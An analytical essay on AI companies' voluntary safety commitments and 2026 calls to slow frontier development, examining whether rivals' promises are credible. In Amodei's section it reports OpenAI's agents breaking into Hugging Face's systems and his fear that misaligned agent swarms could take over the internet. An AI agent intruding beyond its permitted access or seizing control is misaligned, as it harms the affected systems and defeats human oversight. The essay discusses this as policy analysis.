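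The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven original companies averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices matched the commitments better. If so, signing early was a sign that a company was already careful, much as promises in some laboratory experiments showed who was trustworthy but did not make people more trustworthy.

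Results for individual promises varied even more than results for companies.

| Promise | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

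Every company describes what its models can do, because that helps to sell them. All 16 also received the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. They scored much lower on promises that take effort and bring in no customers.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) scored two points out of three. However, companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Protecting weights matters for any slowdown because a stolen model could give the lead to someone who had promised nothing.

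The scores in this audit measure how well companies documented their good conduct. A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The audit also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since it includes no similar companies that refused to sign. A rival deciding whether to trust the companies would have had much the same documents to go on.

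### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates as well as the leading American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

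This commitment goes well beyond those of 2023 because it could stop a training run. It is also unconditional, so a company is supposed to stop even if its rivals carry on. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also change a threshold that it is about to cross.

Several companies published their frameworks in the weeks before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models, and said it would produce a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the finished framework in August 2025. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with such frameworks by early 2026. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore had none a year after the deadline.

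The best-known dispute concerned Google. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests, and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments on transparency. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and that the model had undergone safety checks, including by outside testers. Although the commitments, the release and the delay were all public, neither side could prove its case, because the commitments don't specify how soon after a release a company has to report.

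### The White House accord of September 2026

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft, AMD and other technology companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

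In the model by Baliga and Sjöström, a promise is informative because some players decline to make it. That inference is hard to draw here because an absent signature might mean that a company rejected the accord, that it thought the accord was for others, or that its lawyers wanted more time. AMD makes chips and doesn't compete to build the most capable models, and Microsoft had signed the 2023 commitments.

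Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company is to have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, both in training and after deployment, and ensure that it doesn't break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
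- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company can train new models.

Wang and colleagues found that nobody had to check the 2023 commitments, a flaw that the external audit partly corrects. But the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

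There is little evidence so far that the signatories have implemented the accord. More than two months after the signing, the external audits and board reviews were still partly plans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees decisions about risk, which is close to what the fourth layer requires. But OpenAI set up that committee in 2024, before the accord. Better evidence would be a control that a signatory lacked in September and has since added, or a model that a company held back because its new auditor found a fault.

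### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the oldest and boldest promise about a rival. OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

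Keeping this promise would take one developer out of the race, which makes a catastrophe much less likely in Gan's model of three laboratories. The promise could also give the leading developer less reason to cut corners, if its closest competitor was about to start assisting it.

But OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to success. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements" that a rival would have to negotiate at the height of the race. If several companies made the same promise and each thought itself the most careful, each would wait for the others to step aside. The promise also takes effect only when the end of the race is in sight, which is when promises are hardest to keep. The charter even includes a reason to keep the lead, since it states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of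 AI capabilities" to have any influence.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that do not mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). In them, the company pledges to be open about when and how its principles might change. But the 2018 charter, with its promise to step aside, was still on OpenAI's website in June. A rival that had relied on that promise when planning its own pace would have had no formal notice of withdrawal and could not have been sure whether the promise still stood.

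### Permission to match a less careful rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its most capable models need. OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of this clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

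OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions only if it can "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". An internal safety advisory group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

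Under the last condition, a company could lower its safeguards only to just above the level of the least careful company. If safeguards were scored out of 100, and company A required 80 but company B released a model with 50, A could drop to 51. If B had the same clause, it couldn't use A's change as a reason to go lower, because A's safeguards would still be stronger.

It would stop there only if the companies measured safeguards the same way. Suppose each underrates the other's by a fifth, perhaps because it knows its own in more detail. A would see B's 50 as 40 and drop to just above 40. B would then see A's level as about 32 and drop to just above that. Neither would have lied or broken its own rule, but their safeguards would have fallen from 80 and 50 to about 40 and 32.

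The requirement to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously should help prevent this, but it is hard to meet because companies publish so little. In Wang and colleagues' audit, 11 of 16 companies had no published evidence on protecting model weights, and an outsider couldn't tell which had poor security and which just hadn't disclosed their practices. An honest company could therefore seldom use the clause, while one looking for an excuse might treat a rival's silence as proof.

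Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Under the framework, the advisory group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning models other companies have already released, when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. If a dangerous ability is already widely available, another model with it adds less risk, and the group may accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI promises to publicly acknowledge formal adjustments to the requirements, but that promise does not cover this assessment.

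*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) examines which actions the policy requires and which it only encourages or allows. The conclusion stated in the title is about what the policy's wording guarantees, and a company can do more than its policy requires.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework said that the company expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the highest level of danger. In August 2026 OpenAI was still rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, but still linked to the 2025 update of the framework. The expected revision seems to have come too late, although by then OpenAI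 had become stricter in practice, pausing some training and keeping its largest planned run on hold.

Google DeepMind published a similar reservation two months before OpenAI, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind described certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry, on the grounds that they do society little good unless all the relevant developers apply them. It said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations did the same. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind did not promise to remain more careful than the rival or to announce that it was relying on the reservation, and it decides for itself whether enough others have acted.

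### How Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many later frameworks. The company described it as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did.

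Williams and Freund point out that even the first version of Anthropic's commitment contained an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception in a footnote. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to act.

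Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply with its policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. But Anthropic could also change the policy, and its record of revisions shows that in the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question didn't warrant such protection. In 2024 it had reported completing a round of tests three days late, and had extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. These are small matters that Anthropic disclosed itself, but they show that the company both wrote the policy and judged its own compliance.

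On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pause commitment. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Futurism.

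Anthropic gave other reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and no single company could provide some of the safeguards that future models might need. For example, the research organisation RAND had said in a report that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

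The main argument depends on whether a careful company that stays in the race adds danger of its own. Gan's model implies that it does, in which case the company's safety research has to make up for the added danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company adds no danger unless it takes the lead. Anthropic's reasoning requires either an assumption close to Fudenberg and Koh's or great confidence in its safety research.

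Williams and Freund were critical at first. They argue that the old commitment had discouraged releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because the public would have noticed, and that an actual pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger. They report that some people had believed the commitment was binding, that Anthropic had not corrected them, and that these people lost trust in its promises. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign more for regulation.

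They came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and think it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it wouldn't honour. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered a pause. In its place, the company publishes a list of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models that it uses only internally.

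Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared the system with outsiders it paid to do the same task. Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it had met it, so this is decent evidence that the company made an effort, but weaker evidence that it succeeded.

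### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

An appendix to the new policy contains promises that explicitly depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
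| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that its risks are contained | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying as needed |
| One competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| None of these | No delay |

The last row follows from the other three and covers the most worrying situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless or their conduct is unknown. Anthropic has promised to keep its existing safeguards in that situation but has not promised to slow down.

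The promise to match careful competitors is the one that could spread restraint, because each company that showed it was careful would bring Anthropic closer to being obliged to follow. But the promise can take effect only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive company could block it, however careful that company was in private. If there were five competitors, all careful, and Anthropic had an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all five only 33 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure would be 77 per cent.

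Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its "best judgment". It adds that such promises may help avoid a race to the bottom, to the extent that competitors also put safety first and invest in showing that they do. A competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down has some reason to do this, but not much if the other four might stay silent.

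Williams and Freund also point out that the policy's starting point has changed. Previously, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the change would make little difference, since either rule would lead a company to match its rivals.

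If two companies couldn't see what the other was doing, both would keep their strong safeguards under Anthropic's old rule, but under the new rule both would stay at the lower level, even if each was willing to do more. OpenAI's clause resembles the old rule because OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has been careless before it lowers its own safeguards. A rule that requires proof of carelessness protects restraint much better than one that requires proof of care when developers can seldom check on each other. Its drawback, as Anthropic complained, is that a careful company may fall behind while it waits for proof.

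### Imitation in both directions

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first safety framework with broadly similar ones within months, and governments later used the idea in laws. This is the best evidence that one company's voluntary restraint can encourage others, although publishing a framework requires far less of a company than pausing a training run.

The exceptions spread too. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind published one in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Within about six months, three of the leading developers had reserved the right to be less careful if others were. They may have copied one another or responded separately to the same competition. Williams and Freund fear that Anthropic's later withdrawal of its pause commitment will give other companies an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports. Semafor noted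 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Each company's exception also makes the others' promises less valuable. If A's safeguards depend on B's and B's depend on A's, an outsider cannot predict from either policy what will happen when a third company releases something reckless. Both might keep their safeguards, or both might use their exceptions at about the same time. In stag hunt terms, the clauses let each company match what it expects the others to do, but they give it no new reason to expect restraint.

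The companies' conduct later in 2026 suggests that a company can drop a promise and still show restraint. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and in November it announced the training delay, which Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* also reported. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Each company acted on its own judgement of its own models. Neither presented its delay as a response to a rival's restraint, so the delays don't test the conditional clauses.

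## The September 2026 statements on slowing AI development

On Saturday 12 September 2026, senior figures at four leading AI developers agreed within nine hours of each other that development should slow down. This is the closest that leading developers have come to publicly assuring each other of restraint. Statements they and their staff made over the summer help to explain what they were agreeing to.

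### The summer before

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published *When AI builds itself*, a paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development, and proposed to help build systems that would let developers verify one another's restraint. It wrote that if such systems existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

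This is a forecast with two conditions, which is weaker than a promise. According to the paper, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic thought that a company pausing alone would achieve much less and would mainly change who was in the lead.

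In August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training. Anthropic saw no need to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This was consistent with the June paper, because only one rival had paused and no system existed to verify the pause. But anyone who took the paper as an offer to follow a rival's example would have been disappointed.

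The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Hunters in a stag hunt need common knowledge of one another's intentions. The statement helped establish common knowledge of what the signatories wanted, but not of what their employers planned to do.

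Several of the companies' leaders had already expressed similar views. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test frontier models before release, and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, had suggested that competitors review one another's models. In the days before the essay, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). That week Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that the company and its competitors might be unable to control what they were building. The essay may therefore have made an existing agreement public more than it changed anyone's mind.

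### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. US Eastern time, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, reports that in January Amodei had considered slowing down basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet. He believed that delaying critical levels of capability by even a year or two could greatly reduce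 the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer hosts embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, the one after that would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the hardest would substantially limit the overall rate of development. Anthropic committed only to the first of the three steps.

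An hour after the essay appeared, Musk reposted it with the words "Dario is right". In 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but also launched xAI, now SpaceXAI, so his support for a slowdown is weak evidence of what his company will do.

Altman replied at 12:30 p.m. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to host independent evaluators too. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

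The next day, Altman wrote that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures have significant costs. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI had begun to prepare explicit safety cases, which are structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe, before training runs that it expected to raise a model's capabilities significantly. OpenAI's new safety monitoring also adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required, according to Constantin's report, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips could do about a sixth less monitored work.

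### What the four companies committed themselves to

The table sorts the September statements, along with Anthropic's from June, by how much they required.

| Company | Endorsement of a slowdown | Promise conditional on rivals | Unconditional commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's essay | The June forecast that it would slow if others verifiably did | To host embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI | Altman's posts | None | To host embedded evaluators |
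| SpaceXAI | Musk's post | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis's post | None | None |

Both unconditional commitments were to allow outside observation. No company named a model it would delay or a training run it would postpone. Altman came closest to promising restraint, but his phrase "slower than it otherwise could be" describes any speed below the maximum.

OpenAI's actions went further than its statements. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, it had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before offering the model to a limited set of users, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI could have made these delays part of an assurance by stating how long they would last or what it wanted from rivals in return.

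OpenAI promised to host evaluators two and a half hours after Anthropic did. This fits what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to match it. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. But a company can host evaluators without falling behind its competitors, so the spread of this promise is weak evidence that a slowdown would spread too.

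The companies' promise to give evaluators full employee-like access was specific enough for outsiders to notice when they fell short. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them all the access promised, partly because they had intellectual property to protect. Nobody could make a similar judgement about pacing, since no company had said how fast it would go.

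### The releases that followed

At least three of the four companies released frontier models in the twelve weeks after the essay. Anthropic's release dates come from Tech Trenches, and Google's come from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| Company | Frontier models released from 12 September to early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
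| Google | Four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra |

Tech Trenches points out that Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, and that the products Anthropic was selling that quarter arrived on schedule. These releases don't show whether any company slowed down, because a delay is the difference between when a company released a model and when it would otherwise have done so, and outsiders see only the first date. Fable 5.2, for example, came out on 9 November. If Anthropic had originally planned to release it on 1 October, it delayed the model by more than five weeks, but if the planned date was 1 December, it brought the release forward by three weeks.

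Releases also lag behind decisions about training. If a model took six months from the start of pretraining to release, and a developer began to pace its pretraining on 12 September, the change would not have shown in its releases until the following March. Models released that autumn were probably well into development before the essay appeared.

Counting models doesn't measure progress, because a company could release one large improvement as a single model or divide it among four. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

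The record is therefore weak evidence of whether a company was pacing itself, and how weak depends on how likely paced and racing developers each were to release a model. Suppose a paced developer had an 80 per cent chance of releasing a frontier model in those twelve weeks, and a racing one had a 95 per cent chance. An observer who began with even odds that a company was pacing itself should lower that probability only to 46 per cent after seeing a release, but raise it to 80 per cent if there was none. A long gap without releases would have been stronger evidence about restraint than the releases are, but none of the four had promised one.

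### Who should act first

Supporters of a slowdown disagreed about whether companies should wait for governments. In his comment on the July statement, Schulman hoped that developers would voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms before the US government became involved. Altman took a similar view in September, welcoming a federal framework but seeing no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work on safety. According to TheWrap's summary of a report by The Information, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had quietly discussed a safety standards body, and Altman believed they would have to create it without the government's support.

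Amodei also wanted voluntary steps, but thought regulation was the most effective way to pace development because it would cover companies that were unwilling to cooperate. This is an advantage over an assurance, since a single company determined to race can undo everyone else's restraint. Altman's approach is faster, and standards that developers had already tested would give legislators something to copy.

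David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic believed what they were saying, nothing stopped them from slowing down immediately. He said their easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and that making regulation a condition looked like blackmail. He dared them to pace themselves voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know they were seeking rules that favoured them.

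Sacks is right that each company could slow down without a law. But refusing to slow down alone would not prove a company insincere, since even a sincere developer in a stag hunt will race if it expects its rivals to. His challenge to the companies to agree on a slowdown is harder to answer, because they had an obvious opportunity that weekend to say what each would do if the others did the same. The legal risk of such an agreement may partly explain their caution. His test also has a practical flaw, since a company that had quietly accepted the dare would have had no way to prove it.

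### Share offerings and self-interest

Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives since June. According to Channel NewsAsia, the company had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidentially for its stock market listing three days before it published the paper. A Chinese research centre drew attention to the timing in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the paper was a genuine call to slow down and said that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk endorsed a slowdown in a post in September, but Giansiracusa's prediction that he would never carry one out remains untested.

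By September the share offering was close. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but observed that he was not worried enough to delay the offering. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that regulation would burden new companies and protect established ones. Berkowitz also saw a political motive, since members of Congress were calling for action before the midterm elections and endorsing a milder slowdown might help the industry avoid a harsher one.

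These interests are a good reason to discount the statements, but they don't show that the statements were false. A company would have wanted to look responsible before a listing whether or not it meant to slow down. Self-interest can also make a company more likely to keep a promise. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that safety credibility is "the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". If she is right, Anthropic's shareholders would lose money if the public caught the company breaking its promises, which gives its managers a reason to keep them. That reason is weaker where a breach would stay hidden, as it might in a training run.

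OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 may have been a less costly signal than it looks. The company gave up an early chance to raise money from the public, but its finance chief had told employees in August that a listing could come as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. If that was already the plan, Altman gave up very little. Postponing a listing also slows training only if it leaves the company with less to spend on it.

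Musk had his own interests. Anthropic was a major customer of his data centres, and developers that are behind gain when the leaders slow down.

### The lead over China

Amodei argued that democracies could slow AI development on their own only up to a point. If American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese developers, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In November he put that lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker.

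His limit follows from arithmetic if Chinese developers keep a constant speed whatever the Americans do. If American developers are nine months ahead and slow to three-quarters of the Chinese speed, they lose a quarter of a month of lead every month. The lead then lasts 36 months, during which they make 27 months' worth of progress. At half speed, the lead lasts 18 months and they make nine months' worth. Either way, they gain nine months for safety work before the Chinese developers catch up. A lead of six to 12 months therefore can't provide all of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped for unless the Chinese developers also slow down. They might slow somewhat unintentionally if their progress depends partly on learning from American models.

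In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, accepts that the American lead is limited. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so no plausible lead would be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In November, Amodei held that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

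The two men disagree about whether restraint would persuade a rival or merely help it. The early reactions supported Amodei's pessimism. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". But Chinese readers were responding to an essay that also called for tighter US export controls on chips, so the newspaper's hostility is weak evidence of how China would respond to an American pause.

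An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, applied the model by Roussel and colleagues to this problem. It placed Amodei's essay in a part of the model called Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from racing there, but a shortage of chips does not. The article criticized Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing. In the model, a larger prize for winning leaves less room for mutual restraint, so President Trump made agreement harder by telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins".

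### What the exchange changed

Before 12 September, each developer might have suspected that its rivals saw no need to slow down. Afterwards, leaders of all four had said publicly that development was going too fast or should slow, and each could see that the others had read the essay. In stag hunt terms, learning that a rival also fears a disaster should make a developer more confident that the rival will hold back.

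The statements could not raise that confidence much, because a developer that planned to race would have had every reason to make them too. This is Aumann's objection, and it applies most strongly to developers that are behind. A refusal to join in would have made the other statements more informative, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but none of the four refused. Meta did not respond when TheWrap asked about the proposal. It may have disagreed, or its press office may just have been busy.

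The exchange also left out almost all the requirements for a pause that Anthropic had described in June. Nobody specified what would trigger a slowdown, what would end it or who would settle disputes. The White House Accord, which the companies signed 17 days later, added safety controls but no limit on the speed of development. Without an agreed pace, even honest developers could disagree about whether one of them had broken its assurance.

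The companies also did not say how they would respond if a rival kept racing. A developer that learned in October that a rival was doing so could not have accused it of breaking its word. Each company could have partly addressed these problems by naming its next large training run and the earliest date the run would begin. Rivals could then have compared this with what they later learned from leaks, filings and former employees.

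## What outsiders can see of a slowdown

Rivals can learn more from leaks, filings and former employees at some stages of development than at others. They can watch a data centre being built over a year, but they may never hear of a model that a company uses only internally. The table gives a rough estimate for each stage of how long a rival would take to find out.

| What a developer might limit | Where rivals could learn of it | Likely delay | Main source of error |
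|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Suppliers' filings, satellite images, planning records | Often none, since construction is slow | Capacity may arrive late or do other work |
| Large training runs | Leaks, staff who change employer, suppliers | Weeks to many months | Rumours confuse experiments with full runs |
| Internal use of a model | Staff, accidents, evaluators | Up to four months in one recent case; sometimes never | Outsiders may not know that the model exists |
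| Resources for capabilities instead of safety | Company reports, published research, evaluators | Months | The company decides what counts as safety |
| Releases | The product itself | Hours | A missing release can have many causes |

### Chips and data centres

Satellite images show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines long before its computers are running. Outsiders can also learn about a developer's contracts, often from the other company's accounts. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, published in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. TeraWulf, which runs data centres, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in 2027 and 2028.

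The largest deals are harder to see. Google has reportedly agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its chips, and Anthropic's deal with Amazon is reportedly worth nearly $100 billion, but both suppliers report these only within larger totals. Local opposition or problems connecting to the grid can also delay contracted capacity, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. A rival that added up the contracts might therefore overestimate what Anthropic could do next year.

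Some of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and SpaceX, are also its competitors. As Anthropic's landlord, SpaceX can measure how much power Anthropic's machines draw, so it might notice if they fell idle. It would have more trouble telling whether they were training a model or serving customers, and its contract may forbid it from using what it learns.

Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their contract on 90 days' notice. Cancelling would be an unusually visible form of restraint by Anthropic, because SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue and would probably have to tell its investors. But Anthropic could still rent the same capacity from somebody else.

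Rivals that watched only chips and data centres would have missed a recent speed-up in Anthropic's AI development. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had until October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

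### Training runs, internal models and safety work

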